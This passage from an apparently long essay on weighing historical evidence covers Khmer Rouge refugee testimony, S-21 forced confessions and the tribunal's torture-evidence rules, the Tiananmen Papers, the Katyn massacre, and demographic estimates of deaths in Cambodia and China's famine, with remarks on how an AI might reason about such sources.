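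Testimony is stronger when people with different motives agree, such as refugees, who had reasons to condemn the Khmer Rouge, and former cadres, who had reasons to play down what they had done. Kiernan quotes a participant in the evacuation of Oudong, a town the Khmer Rouge captured in March 1974, who recalled the Khmer Rouge burning houses and executing uniformed soldiers. A French reporter passed through the town a year later and saw no sign of executions, but that does not contradict the participant's account.

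Foreign governments' accounts are harder to use as independent corroboration. Early in 1978, when Vietnam and Cambodia were at war, Hanoi's accounts of Khmer Rouge massacres closely matched the refugees' stories. Some of this agreement may not have been independent, even though Vietnam had been an ally of the Khmer Rouge and was unfriendly to the American press. In February, Hanoi radio cited reports of executions in the world press, so on that point it may have been repeating the refugees. Its reports from Vietnamese villages near the border, however, could contain new evidence.

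### What an AI could have said in 1977

An AI answering in the summer of 1977 could have said with confidence that the Khmer Rouge had emptied the cities by force, imposed exhausting labour and killed many people connected with the old government. It could have added that they had probably executed at least tens of thousands of people, and possibly more than 100,000. It should have said that hunger and disease probably made the total death toll much higher, but that nobody had a reliable count.

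Taking a midpoint between "thousands" and 1.2 million would have been a mistake, because the lower figure covered only executions and the higher one covered deaths from every cause. Barron and Paul's own figure for executions was 100,000 or more. The AI should also have told the user that the American bombing and the civil war had badly damaged Cambodia's farming, that most testimony came from people who had reached Thailand, and that conditions elsewhere in Cambodia might differ. It was still uncertain whether the leadership had ordered most of the killings.

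If the user had mentioned the photographs or the interview with Khieu Samphan, the AI should have said that both were doubtful and that its answer did not depend on them. It could also have said what would change its mind, such as refugees from other provinces describing adequate food and no executions. But the people Ponchaud had interviewed by February 1978, who had fled eight provinces during 1977, generally agreed that 1975 had been hard, 1976 harder and 1977 terrible. He now regarded 100,000 executions as an absolute minimum, so an AI answering then should have raised its own estimate.

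## Forced confessions, leaked papers and forgeries

In January 1979, Vietnamese troops found the files of S-21, a Khmer Rouge prison. Refugees could say almost nothing about it because the Khmer Rouge kept it secret and killed nearly everyone they sent there. The prison held more than 14,000 people, and fewer than a dozen left alive, according to the University of California Press page for David Chandler's history, *Voices from S-21*. Adam's *The Tuol Sleng Archives and the Cambodian Genocide* puts the number of victims at 20,000. The files include more than 4,000 confessions, according to a synopsis of Chandler's book from the bookseller Blackwell's.

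Much of what the prisoners confessed to was plainly untrue. They said they had spied for the CIA, the KGB (the Soviet security service) or Vietnam, often after torture. The confessions are good evidence about the people who extracted them, but almost worthless as evidence of spying.

### What Chandler learned from false confessions

In August 2009 Chandler testified as an expert witness at the trial of Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, who had run S-21. His evidence is in the *Transcript of Trial Proceedings* (2009) of the joint tribunal, officially the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC). Chandler said that the interrogators considered anyone who had been arrested guilty, and that their job was to produce a confession to match. If they got confessions from 99 per cent of real spies and 98 per cent of innocent people, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.01, so a confession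 would barely change the probability that the prisoner was a spy.

The prison's other records are more informative about who was arrested and when. Adam lists arrest forms, photographs of new prisoners, and daily charts of where they came from and what work they had done. A chart the judges showed Chandler listed 1,963 arrests in 1976, 5,790 in 1977 and 2,879 in 1978. These add up to 10,632, well short of 14,000, so the chart is a better guide to the timing of the purges than to the total.

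The choice of victims shows what the leaders feared. At first, most prisoners had links to the government that the Khmer Rouge had overthrown. From late 1976 the party increasingly arrested its own members. It suspected cadres in the Eastern Zone, many of whom had fought alongside the Vietnamese. In the north-west, where the party's policies had led to disaster, the leaders blamed sabotage by the well-educated cadres in charge. In 1978 they turned on railway and factory workers, apparently because these groups included many able-bodied men who might join a revolt.

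The confessions also show what interrogators were told to find. They first looked for links to the CIA, then to the KGB, and later to Vietnam. Some interrogators who later became prisoners wrote that they had not known what the CIA was. ADHOC's *Why were S-21 prisoners accused of being spies for the CIA* reports that Duch told Chum Mey, a survivor, that the term was a label for people who opposed the organisation. Prisoners also had to name their supposed accomplices. According to the KRT Trial Monitor, a series of observers' reports on the trial, Chandler believed that interrogators told them to list everyone they knew.

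In 1978 several prisoners said they had dug tunnels in Phnom Penh and hidden Vietnamese soldiers inside. Chandler argued that if any of this had been true, the prison would have sent people out with shovels and guns to find the tunnels and the soldiers. He concluded that such stories were useful mainly because they confirmed what senior leaders wanted to believe. This is partly an argument from silence, and some files are missing. But a hunt for enemy soldiers under the capital would probably have left some trace in an archive of hundreds of thousands of pages.

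Some details in the confessions are probably true. Low-ranking soldiers complained that they had too little food, no free time and no chance to go home. The interrogators had no obvious reason to invent these complaints, because they were looking for foreign plots. Chandler also thought that some people must have conspired against the regime, but he would not say which plots were real. The interrogators had made innocent people confess too, so real conspirators were very hard to identify.

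The archive is weaker evidence of what Pol Pot and his colleagues decided. A party decision of 30 March 1976 authorised the "smashing" of enemies, and Chandler called it the closest thing historians had to a smoking gun. Someone found the only surviving copy by chance in a house, and he thought this was in 1980. He said the rest of the leadership's papers would give historians a completely new history of the regime. According to *David Chandler*, the ECCC tribunal's summary of his evidence, the judges quoted his description of the document in their findings.

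### The tribunal's rule on torture

Courts exclude forced confessions partly for reasons that historians do not share. On the day Chandler testified, a lawyer for some of the victims mentioned confessions by former interrogators. Duch's lawyer objected, and the presiding judge upheld the objection before the victims' lawyer could explain whether she was asking about the content of the confessions. Observers from the KRT Trial Monitor thought the ruling was premature.

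The ECCC's *Decision on Evidence Obtained Through Torture* (2016) set out detailed rules during the trial of Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, and Khieu Samphan. By then the judges had admitted more than 500 confessions, prison notebooks and similar documents, and both sides wanted to use them. Nuon Chea's lawyers argued that some of the confessions could help to clear him, although the prosecution held him responsible for the torture that produced them.

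The judges started from Article 15 of the United Nations Convention against Torture (1984), which bars courts from using a statement made under torture. Its only exception allows courts to use such a statement against someone accused of torture, "as evidence that the statement was made".

The judges then had to decide how to establish that a prisoner had made a statement under torture. This is hard to prove because torturers work in secret, and about four decades had passed, so the judges required only a "real risk" of torture. They found this risk for confessions from S-21 and other security centres, but either side could try to show that a particular statement was an exception. The bar applied equally to the prosecution and the defence.

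Some information in the files was not part of the prisoner's statement, so the ban did not cover it. Lawyers could use names and the dates of arrest, imprisonment or execution if staff had recorded them at registration or on a confession's cover page, but they could not take the same facts from the confession itself. They could also use notes that interrogators or their superiors had written on a confession, especially notes about what to do next. The judges allowed interrogators' notebooks too, as long as nobody used them to show that a prisoner had told the truth.

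The hardest issue was what the exception allowed. The majority held that a confession could help show what officials did in response to it. If a prisoner named ten people and the police then arrested them, the confession could be evidence of how the purge worked, whether or not the ten had done anything. A lawyer could also ask a witness whether he had ever learned that a prisoner had accused him, but could not read out a prisoner's description of a man as oppressive and ask a witness whether she agreed.

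Judge Claudia Fenz disagreed with this part of the decision. In *Reasons for Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge Fenz* (2016), she argued that the majority had allowed every use of a statement obtained through torture except one, when the treaty allowed only one use. She read the treaty's exception as covering only proof that the statement existed, and arguably that torture had produced it.

| Use of an S-21 confession | Majority | Fenz |
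|---|---|---|
| To show that what the prisoner said was true | No | No |
| To show that the statement exists, as evidence of torture | Yes | Yes |
| To use an arrest date from the cover, or an interrogator's note | Yes | Yes |
| To show that officials arrested people because the prisoner had named them | Yes | No |

The majority feared that a narrower rule would protect torturers by keeping out evidence of their acts. Fenz replied that rules of evidence often make convictions harder, and that the treaty's drafters had rejected a proposal to let courts use such statements freely against the torturer. Her reading fits the wording of the treaty better. But historians can safely draw the majority's inference, because a confession can cause an arrest whether it is true or false.

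The judges gave several reasons for the bar. Statements made under torture are unreliable, and excluding them removes a motive for torture and keeps the court from lending legitimacy to it. The European Court of Human Rights, which they quoted, would exclude such evidence "however reliable", so a ruling that a statement is inadmissible is not a finding that it is false. A historian who examines the soldiers' complaints does not help to convict anyone, so deterrence gives no reason to ignore them. Deterrence may matter more to an AI discussing a government that still forces people to confess, because if AIs repeated those confessions as fact, the government would have another reason to extract them.

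### The Tiananmen Papers

Historians doubt what the S-21 confessions claim, but with *The Tiananmen Papers*, a book published in 2001, they also have to ask whether the documents are genuine. The book appeared to reproduce secret Chinese records of how the leadership decided to use the army against protesters in Beijing in June 1989. According to The Nation's *The ‘Tiananmen Papers’*, the compiler, who used the pseudonym Zhang Liang, said he had copied the documents by hand at an undisclosed time and place and smuggled out transcriptions of some of them on computer disks. Transcriptions have no original signatures, stamps or paper for experts to examine.

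Andrew Nathan, a political scientist at Columbia University, edited the book with Perry Link. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they and Orville Schell, who wrote the afterword, spent months questioning the compiler and comparing the documents with other evidence. The other China specialists they consulted also considered the material authentic, though not with complete certainty. Nathan told PBS that he could say little about the compiler, who had taken a tremendous risk. Link told Princeton University that he did not doubt the "basic authenticity" of the material, but wondered how the compiler had decided what to include.

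These are good reasons to take the book seriously, but they can't replace the originals. The compiler's secrecy is weak evidence either way, since a real leaker would need it for protection and a forger would also find it convenient.

Alfred Chan, in *The Tiananmen Papers Revisited* (2004), argued that the Chinese edition of the papers was part fiction and part documentary history, based on open and semi-open sources. He thought someone had pieced together the supposed transcripts of top-level meetings afterwards. He noted that the editors partly admitted this by describing many key documents as "reconstructed", though they didn't explain what the compiler had used. In *Deng Xiaoping’s May 17 Speech in Zhang Liang, June Fourth*, Chan called a "reconstructed authentic document" a contradiction in terms.

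A timeline by the publisher Bao Pu, from Minjian Danganguan (2024), lists more specific problems. The political scientist Lowell Dittmer pointed out in 2001 that reports from bodies such as the Beijing party committee matched material already in circulation, but that the records of leaders' meetings were doubtful. The record of a meeting on 25 April 1989 differed significantly from an account by Zhao Ziyang, the party leader whom the elders removed that year. Parts of Deng Xiaoping's talk of 31 May, which the government had published in 1993, appeared in several places in the book.

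In another passage, Yang Shangkun, China's president, calls General Xu Qinxian the son of another general, Xu Haidong. They were not father and son. People make such mistakes in real meetings, but Yang was a senior military leader and would probably have known. The mistake more likely came from someone who wrote the scene later.

Within days, China's foreign ministry called the papers fabricated. It gave no details, so its denial is much weaker evidence than Chan's objections. The papers' agreement with published sources is also weak evidence that the secret parts are genuine, because a forger could have read the same sources.

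Without the originals, a historian can treat the book as a possibly well-informed reconstruction. If a passage also appears in an open source, it is better to cite that source. An AI should not present the dialogue as the leaders' exact words. The evidence that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing does not depend on this book, so it would remain even if all the transcripts were invented.

### The Katyn inquiry

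The Soviet government both hid and manufactured evidence about the Katyn massacre. In April 1943 German radio announced that soldiers had found the graves of Polish officers near Smolensk, and blamed the Soviet secret police. Germany had an obvious reason to make this accusation, since it might split Germany's enemies. The Red Army recaptured the area that September. Secret police officers then spent about three months at the site, preparing witnesses and documents, before an official commission arrived in January 1944.

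The surgeon Nikolai Burdenko led the commission. Its report stated that the Poles had been working in camps near Smolensk when the Germans captured them in 1941, and that a German unit had shot them that autumn. The commission cited local witnesses and papers from the bodies, dated as late as June 1941. It put the number of dead at 11,000. The Germans had also claimed more than 10,000, but the graves at Katyn held fewer than half that many bodies. The two enemies had given similar, badly inflated numbers, quite possibly because one borrowed from the other.

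The report's serious problems were visible even before the archives opened. The prisoners' letters to their families had stopped in the spring of 1940. When Poland's prime minister asked Stalin about the missing officers in December 1941, Stalin suggested that they might have escaped to Manchuria. If the Germans had captured them a few months earlier, he would have had good reason to say so. At the Nuremberg trials in 1946, the Soviet prosecutors blamed a unit under a Colonel Ahrens. Ahrens testified that he had taken command only in November 1941, after most of the alleged shootings. The judges did not mention Katyn in their verdict.

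In the late 1980s Soviet researchers found records of guards moving the prisoners towards the execution sites in the spring of 1940. The Soviet government admitted in April 1990 that the NKVD was responsible for the killings. In 1991 a former NKVD chief in Kalinin (now Tver) described shootings in that city, and investigators found Polish remains at the burial site nearby.

In October 1992 Boris Yeltsin's government released the order itself. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, had proposed shooting 14,700 prisoners from camps and 11,000 from prisons. Stalin and three colleagues signed the proposal, and the Politburo approved it on 5 March 1940. Conquest gave the number killed as 25,700, but that is the total Beria proposed. A 1959 report by the head of the KGB, released with the order, gives the number recorded as shot as 21,857, including 4,421 at Katyn.

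Yeltsin had something to gain, because he was fighting the Communist Party in Russia's Constitutional Court at the time. Some Russian communists have called the order a forgery, but even if it were one, the evidence from 1990 and 1991 would still show that the NKVD killed the prisoners. The order added proof that Stalin and the Politburo had approved the killings. It did not list the victims or their burial sites.

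Russia's parliament accepted in November 2010 that Stalin and other Soviet leaders had ordered the massacre. Some later official statements have been less clear. Prosecutors in Tver objected to a plaque commemorating the Polish victims on the former NKVD building, saying that documents did not support its text. The plaque came down in May 2020. The prosecutors' objection is weak evidence because it did not account for the order, the transfer records or the graves.

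### Testing a document that may be false

The S-21 archive has also faced an accusation of forgery. Pol Pot later dismissed Tuol Sleng, the name under which the prison became a museum, as a Vietnamese exhibition. Custody is the first thing to check, and it gives his claim some support. According to the publisher ISEAS, the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge assembled the archive in the 1980s with Vietnamese and East German help. Chandler accepted that Vietnamese advisers had influenced the museum, but not that they had invented the prison. Cornell University later filmed the documents on 213 reels, which protects against later changes but not earlier forgery.

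Handwriting and format can help authenticate a document when there is a gap in its chain of custody. Duch's notes are on many of the confessions, and he could have disowned them in court. He disputed some details of Chandler's account, but accepted that S-21 was what Chandler called "an anteroom to death". Translations also need checking against the originals. Someone had written at the top of the English version of one confession that the prisoner completed it before he was tortured. The judges gave the note no weight because it was not on the Khmer original.

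An AI should also look for details that a forger could not have known or would have had trouble keeping consistent. At S-21, a forger would have needed thousands of photographs, arrest records and confessions that fitted together and agreed with the memories of guards whom researchers had not yet found. Chandler interviewed one guard, Kok Sros, in about 1995, before anyone else had questioned him. Years later, Kok Sros could not accurately recall for the court many of the statements Chandler had attributed to him. The early interview is still useful evidence, but nobody can now check it because Chandler no longer had the transcripts.

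Finally, a reader should ask who gains from the document as a whole and from particular passages. Vietnam gained from exposing S-21. But a Vietnamese forger would have had little reason to write confessions about Vietnamese agents and soldiers hidden under Phnom Penh, since such confessions supported the Khmer Rouge's accusations against Vietnam.

An AI usually cannot carry out these checks itself, but it can find out whether anyone has examined the original and tell the user if nobody has. If a user pastes in a supposed secret order that no archive or researcher has described, the AI can explain what the text would show if genuine, but should not treat the order as evidence that the event happened.

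## Estimating deaths from incomplete or false figures

No document lists everyone who died under the Khmer Rouge or in China's famine. The Khmer Rouge kept detailed files on prisoners at S-21 but no national register of deaths, and Chinese registrars missed many deaths. Demographers can still estimate each toll through demographic reconstruction, because people who die are missing from the next population count whether or not anyone recorded their deaths.

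### The balancing equation

A population grows only through births and arrivals, and shrinks only through deaths and departures. A researcher who knows its size at two dates, and every flow except deaths, can therefore work out how many people died. Some of them would have died anyway, so the researcher subtracts the number expected at normal death rates:

excess deaths = starting population − final population + births − expected deaths + arrivals − departures

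Suppose a country has 8.0 million people at the start of a crisis and 6.3 million at the end. Meanwhile 1.0 million children are born, 0.6 million people would normally have died, nobody arrives and 0.2 million leave. In millions, the excess deaths are:

8.0 − 6.3 + 1.0 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.9

The demographer Patrick Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, compares this to finding the shape of a missing jigsaw piece by fitting the others together. If the other pieces are fuzzy, the missing one will be too. In the example, raising the starting population by 0.3 million, to 8.3 million, raises the toll by the same amount, to 2.2 million. A 4 per cent error in the population therefore causes a 16 per cent error in the toll.

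The equation counts only births that actually happened. Crises also prevent births, so using the 1.4 million births expected in peacetime would give a toll of 2.3 million, including 0.4 million people who were never born. Some very large figures for China's famine come from adding missing births to deaths.

### Cambodia

Cambodia held a census in 1962 and not again until 1998. Demographers have to estimate the population when the Khmer Rouge took power by projecting the 1962 figures forward through five years of civil war. They then have to estimate the population when the regime fell by working backwards from a later count, through a famine and large movements of refugees.

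Different choices in the calculation produce very different death tolls. Michael Vickery compared a low estimate of Cambodia's population in 1975 (7.64 million) with a high official figure for 1981 (6.8 million). Because the gap between them was small, he estimated only about 741,000 excess deaths.

Early estimates from interviews held up better than early demographic ones. Ben Kiernan and Stephen Heder each asked survivors about their relatives soon after the Khmer Rouge fell, and both estimated about 1.5 million excess deaths. According to Heuveline, the first demographic estimates centred on one million, and better data later raised them towards or beyond the interviewers' figures. But the interviewers also needed a figure for the 1975 population to turn the share of relatives who had died into a national total.

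By 2015 researchers and the Cambodian government had published nine estimates of excess deaths. Without the highest and lowest, they ranged from 1.0 to 2.1 million, and people often gave the toll as "one to two million". Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, explains that this range does not measure the uncertainty, because each estimate was a single best figure with an error of unknown size. If all the estimates had used the same wrong starting population, they could have agreed closely and still been wrong. Marek Sliwinski did give a range, 1.843 to 1.869 million, but its two ends only reflected two sets of assumptions.

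Heuveline instead tried to measure how much uncertainty in the inputs affected the estimated death toll. He identified 47 inputs, including the share of people the 1962 census missed, the number who fled in 1970 and the number who died in the famine after the regime fell. He gave each input a range of plausible values. A computer drew values at random from these ranges to build 100 versions of the 1975 population and 100 versions of the 1979 population. Pairing every 1975 version with every 1979 version produced 10,000 estimates of the death toll.

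The median toll was 1.9 million, about 21 per cent of everyone who was alive when the regime took power or born under it. In 95 per cent of runs, the toll was between 1.2 and 2.8 million. The range from 1.5 to 2.25 million contained 69 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for the familiar but wider range of one to two million. About one run in 200 gave fewer than a million deaths.

These percentages depend on the spreads Heuveline chose, much as Ellman's range for the Great Terror depends on his judgement about released prisoners. Heuveline made the spreads generous to avoid overstating what specialists agree on. He also treated the inputs as independent, an assumption he thought had little effect over such short periods. His toll stops on 7 January 1979, so it leaves out people who starved later that year, partly because the fighting and upheaval had left crops untended.

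Two experts working for the Khmer Rouge tribunal, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, gave a narrower range of 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, according to *KRT releases demographic survey results* (O'Toole, 2010). Much of the difference is probably because they put the 1975 population between 7.84 and 8.1 million, whereas Heuveline's 95 per cent interval for it was 7.62 to 8.75 million. The experts' range agrees well with his median, but slightly less than half of his runs fall inside it, so it is better to treat the range as a central estimate than as the limits of what is possible.

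The government that Vietnam installed in Cambodia claimed that 3.3 million people had died under the Khmer Rouge. Its officials collected reports of deaths across the country in 1982 and 1983 and added them up without removing duplicates. The records were on paper, and matching the names was almost impossible. The tally also left out some deaths, because officials could not reach some badly affected areas.

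The balancing equation gives a stronger reason to set the tally aside. In the worked example, a toll of 3.3 million would require a starting population of 9.4 million, well above the top of Heuveline's interval for the 1975 population. Fewer than one in a hundred of his runs gave a toll above three million.

The government benefited from a high death toll because the Khmer Rouge were still its enemies, but that alone does not make its statistics false. Outsiders suspected that local officials had inflated its 1980 population count to obtain more aid. The count was about 6.4 million, which falls within Heuveline's 95 per cent interval of 6.10 to 6.64 million for the population when the Khmer Rouge fell, calculated from the 1998 census. The population count was probably quite accurate, even though the count of the dead was not.

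### China's famine

For many years, foreign demographers studying China had little more than press reports, eyewitness accounts and scraps of registration data. According to *Famine in China, 1958–61*, this changed in the early 1980s, when the government released the ages recorded in the 1953 and 1964 censuses and carried out another in 1982. Death rates also became available. The economist Sun Yefang, quoted in The New York Review of Books, wrote that the national rate had risen from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960.

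The censuses helped demographers find deaths that nobody had registered. If the 1964 census counted far fewer 21-year-olds than the 1953 census had counted ten-year-olds, most of the missing had died. Babies who were born and died between the two censuses appeared in neither, but a 1982 survey that asked women about their past births helped demographers estimate how many there were.

Researchers using such data still reached different totals. In 1986 Jiang Zhenghua, a Chinese researcher, estimated 17 million excess deaths, a little more than the 15 million that the official death rates imply. The American demographer Ansley Coale had put the toll at 27 million, and Judith Banister of the US Census Bureau put it at 30 million. Basil Ashton and three colleagues estimated almost 30 million in *Famine in China, 1958-61* (1984).

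Coale, Banister and Ashton's team all relied on the censuses, the registers and the fertility survey, so their agreement is little evidence that those sources were accurate. Li Chengrui, who had run the Chinese statistical bureau that produced the data, later argued that Coale's model contained an error and should have given 22 million deaths. Other demographers can check his objection whatever his interests, because it concerns a calculation.

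Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about how many people would have died in a normal year and how many deaths went unregistered. The table applies different assumptions to Sun Yefang's death rates, using a round population of 660 million. The assumption that a third of deaths went unregistered is only an illustration.

| Assumption | Normal deaths per thousand | Deaths per thousand in 1960 | Excess deaths in 1960 |
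|---|---|---|---|
| Registrars recorded every death | 10.8 | 25.4 | 9.6 million |
| They missed a third of deaths in both years | 16.2 | 38.1 | 14.5 million |
| They missed a third only in the normal year | 16.2 | 25.4 | 6.1 million |
| They missed a third only in 1960 | 10.8 | 38.1 | 18.0 million |

Poor registration can make the toll look too low or too high, depending on when the deaths went unrecorded. Scholars who believe registration was worst before the famine get low totals. Sun (2016) also gets a low total in *Population Change during China's "Three Years of Hardship" (1959–1961)*, and attributes much of the apparent loss to unregistered migration. A researcher who finds unrecorded famine deaths in local files but keeps the official death rate for normal years gets a high total.

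Local sources have generally produced higher figures than national statistics. The historian Cao Shuji used official gazetteers covering about 1,050 counties and estimated 32.5 million deaths. Yang Jisheng drew on Cao's work and other estimates to reach 36 million. The economist Mao Yushi also reached 36 million, using a different method that he explained in the Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old*. He projected pre-famine population growth forward and found that China should have had 711 million people by 1962. The official figure was 659 million, about 52 million lower. He attributed 16 million of the difference to births that never happened and the rest to deaths.

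Yang, by contrast, thought that 40 million births had been lost. History News Network reports that he added these to the deaths to get a total population loss of 76 million. Since the two men disagreed so widely about births, their identical death tolls may be partly a coincidence. An AI that finds 52 or 76 million described as the number killed should check whether the figure includes lost births.

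### The case for 45 million, and against it

Frank Dikötter's estimate of at least 45 million deaths starts from Cao's total of 32.5 million. Dikötter compared the gazetteers with party and police reports from the archives, found that the reports often recorded more deaths, and raised the national figure to match. Bianco (2011), in *Frank Dikötter, Mao's Great Famine*, puts the increase at about 12 million. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, puts it at 50 per cent, but 45 million is only about 38 per cent more than Cao's total.

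Dikötter's best evidence includes a list that Sichuan's head of public security sent to the province's leader, Li Jingquan, in the summer of 1962. Dikötter told the International Herald Tribune that the list put deaths in the province from 1958 to 1961 at 10.6 million. The figure deserves considerable weight because it was damaging to the provincial leadership. It is less clear how far such reports can correct the national total. If officials investigated mainly where the famine was worst, the gazetteers may have missed fewer deaths elsewhere.

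Ó Gráda's main objection is that Dikötter assumed too low a normal death rate, 10 per thousand. The archives do not separate people who died because of the famine from people who would have died anyway, so the estimate depends on this rate. Ó Gráda thinks the rate was probably about 25 per thousand just after the 1949 revolution, and that the government could hardly have cut it to 10 in less than a decade. If it had, he adds, it would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began.

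The choice of normal death rate matters for a place like Sichuan. Suppose the province had 70 million people and the security chief's list covered deaths from every cause. At 10 per thousand, 2.8 million people would have died in four normal years, which leaves 7.8 million excess deaths. At 18 per thousand, about midway between the two rates, 5 million would have died normally, which leaves 5.6 million. The list may also have missed some deaths, in which case the excess would be higher.

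The normal rate had certainly fallen by 1957. Ó Gráda accepts that there had been large vaccination campaigns and that smallpox, plague and cholera had nearly disappeared. Bianco cites official figures showing that infant mortality fell by two-thirds between 1949 and 1957, though he suspects some exaggeration. A normal rate of 25 would therefore be too high for the years just before the famine, but 10 is probably too low.

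Ó Gráda also found weaknesses in how Dikötter's book uses numbers. Dikötter calculated deaths from hunger and disease in labour camps by multiplying a guess at the number of prisoners by an arbitrary death rate of two-fifths. He also cited a fall in births in part of Yunnan province, from 106,000 in 1957 to 59,000 in 1958. Most babies born in 1958 were conceived before the Great Leap could have affected their parents, so the Leap cannot explain most of that fall. These mistakes are a reason to examine the adjustment to Cao's total closely, though they do not show that 45 million is wrong.

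Other writers have judged the estimate less harshly. The political scientist James C. Scott, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, called it ten million higher than most experts' figures but "not preposterous". ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* considers it as plausible as Yang's. Neither addresses the objection about normal deaths.

Later publications give different death tolls. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* (2023) describes the toll as still contested and says the figure mentioned most often is about 30 million. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*, which accompanies data on famines up to 2023, uses 36 million.

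An AI asked about the toll could reply that most serious estimates lie between 17 and 36 million, with many around 30 million. It could add that a higher estimate, 45 million, depends on assuming a low normal death rate and extending local reports to the whole country. Averaging all the published figures would be worse, because several share the same data and each new weak estimate would change the average.

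### Killing, hunger and intent

The balancing equation gives the number of excess deaths but not their causes. For Cambodia, Heuveline tried to separate violent deaths from the rest by age and sex. Disease and hunger usually kill mostly small children and old people, while the Khmer Rouge executed many adults, especially men. He assumed the highest level of natural deaths consistent with the number of survivors in each age group, and counted the remaining deaths as violent.

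The median estimate was 1.09 million violent deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from 728,000 to 1.46 million. More than four-fifths of the victims were male. The estimate for women is very uncertain, with an interval from 11,000 to 398,000, and may be too low because of the assumption about natural deaths. Tabeau and Kheam estimated 800,000 to 1.3 million violent deaths.

Mass graves suggest a similar number. By 2004 the Documentation Center of Cambodia estimated that the graves it had mapped held about 1.11 million bodies. But it relied largely on local witnesses for how the victims had died, and experts had examined remains from only a small fraction of the graves. If some of the dead had starved or died of disease, the close match with Heuveline's median would be partly coincidence. The evidence is stronger against the lowest early estimates, such as the CIA's 50,000 to 100,000 executions.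 None of Heuveline's 10,000 runs produced fewer than 377,000 violent deaths.

Dikötter estimates that officials and militias in China beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death. Ó Gráda finds the accounts of violence compelling but calls the number a weakly supported guess. Killings are also hard to separate from deaths by hunger in places like Neijiang, where cadres withheld food as punishment.

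Population figures can still show who suffered most. According to local gazetteers in Anhui province, the death rate rose to 3.6 times its earlier level in the towns and almost eight times in the countryside. This fits a system that protected urban food supplies at the villages' expense, though it does not show what the leaders expected to happen in the villages.

A death toll of 30 million would not show whether Mao misjudged the harvest or knew that villagers would starve. Ó Gráda blames Mao's policies for the famine but distinguishes "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance" from deliberate starvation. Scott also doubts that Mao intended the deaths in the way Hitler intended those of the Jews. But he quotes Mao calling for larger grain collections in 1959 and suggesting that peasants eat chaff and herbs for half the year, which is evidence that Mao accepted severe hunger.

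The Khmer Rouge tribunal faced a related problem when it considered genocide. Tabeau and Kheam estimated that 18.7 per cent of ethnic Khmers died, compared with about 36 per cent of the Cham, a Muslim minority, and nearly all the Vietnamese still in the country. The prosecutor Andrew Cayley told O'Toole that the figures "speak for themselves" on the intent to destroy a group. The argument is strong for the Vietnamese, because hunger and overwork would hardly have killed nearly everyone in one group while sparing most of the others. The Cham figure is harder to interpret, because death rates seem to have differed considerably even among Khmers. Heder's interviews suggested that a third of Khmer "new people" had died, compared with a quarter of "base people". To show that the Khmer Rouge targeted the Cham as a people, prosecutors also needed orders, witnesses or a pattern of killings that class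 and region could not explain.

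## Later scholarship under political pressure

Most people can't rework China's censuses to estimate how many died in the famine, so they rely on specialists. An AI trained on specialists' writing does much the same. But agreement among specialists is weaker evidence when a government decides who gets grants, who gets published and who can see the files. In the dispute between Sun Jingxian and Yang Jisheng, the government backed one side, but that side also made a statistical argument that outsiders can test.

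### The campaign behind Sun's articles

Sun first set out his argument in full in 2011, in *Studies in Marxism*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Jia Yanmin and Zhu Jin recall in *A Review of the Great Famine Studies by Domestic Scholars* (2015) that it attracted little notice. On 23 August 2013 the academy's weekly newspaper printed another article, in which Sun called the figure of thirty million dead a "massive rumour". According to Garnaut, it contained little new. But Xi Jinping had convened a party conference on ideological work four days earlier, and the authorities were punishing people for spreading rumours online. More of Sun's articles followed in the *Global Times* and in journals run by the party's propaganda department.

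Li Shenming, Sun's patron at the academy, controlled *Studies in Marxism* and headed an institute that gave Sun a fellowship. Li Chengrui, the former head of the statistical bureau, who had estimated 22 million deaths, was also a fellow there. He wrote a preface for Sun's planned book. In the passage Garnaut quotes, Li Chengrui only welcomes the challenge to other researchers and says that debate makes the truth clearer, but readers could easily have taken the preface as support for Sun's figure.

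Yang had backers too, including the Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank that gave the English edition of *Tombstone* its Hayek Prize in 2013. But the two men did not compete on equal terms, because mainland shops could not legally sell *Tombstone*. The academy's newspaper offered Yang space only for a short rejoinder, and he declined. His full reply appeared that December in *Annals of the Yellow Emperor*, a liberal history journal where he was an editor. Garnaut found no case in which the authorities arrested a famine scholar during the campaign.

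Patronage explains why an argument suddenly appears everywhere. It also gives readers a reason to check the argument themselves, since editors who want a particular conclusion may not have checked it properly. But it doesn't refute the argument, so neither the academy's support for Sun nor the Manhattan Institute's support for Yang justifies dismissing their work unread.

### What Sun argued

China's published population totals came from household registers, and they fell from 672.07 million at the end of 1959 to 658.59 million two years later. Sun points out that these totals don't fit the registered births and deaths. Few people entered or left China, so each year's change should equal births minus deaths, but in most years from 1954 to 1982 it did not. He calls the gap the anomalous change:

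anomalous change = change in registered population − (registered births − registered deaths)

In 1960 the registered population fell by 10 million, but registered deaths exceeded births by only 3.04 million. Registered births and deaths therefore don't account for 6.96 million of the fall.

Sun's explanation is migration. A villager who moved to a city during the Great Leap might register there without cancelling the old registration and be counted twice. Between 1956 and 1959 the cities registered a net 30.1 million arrivals, while the villages recorded only 18.18 million departures. That left 11.92 million extra registrations. The government then sent many of these people home. From 1961 to 1963 the cities removed 23.25 million people from their registers, but the villages added only 9.77 million. By Sun's account, the other 13.48 million were alive but unregistered.

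From 1960 to 1964, the anomalous loss came to 26.44 million. Sun attributes 11.62 million of it to officials cancelling duplicate registrations and 14.82 million to people who were missing from the registers until later.

He estimated deaths in a separate calculation. In 2013 he had put "nutritional deaths", a category he invented, below 2.5 million. In 2016 he estimated 3.66 million excess deaths. The two figures may not conflict, because he notes that starvation caused only part of the excess.

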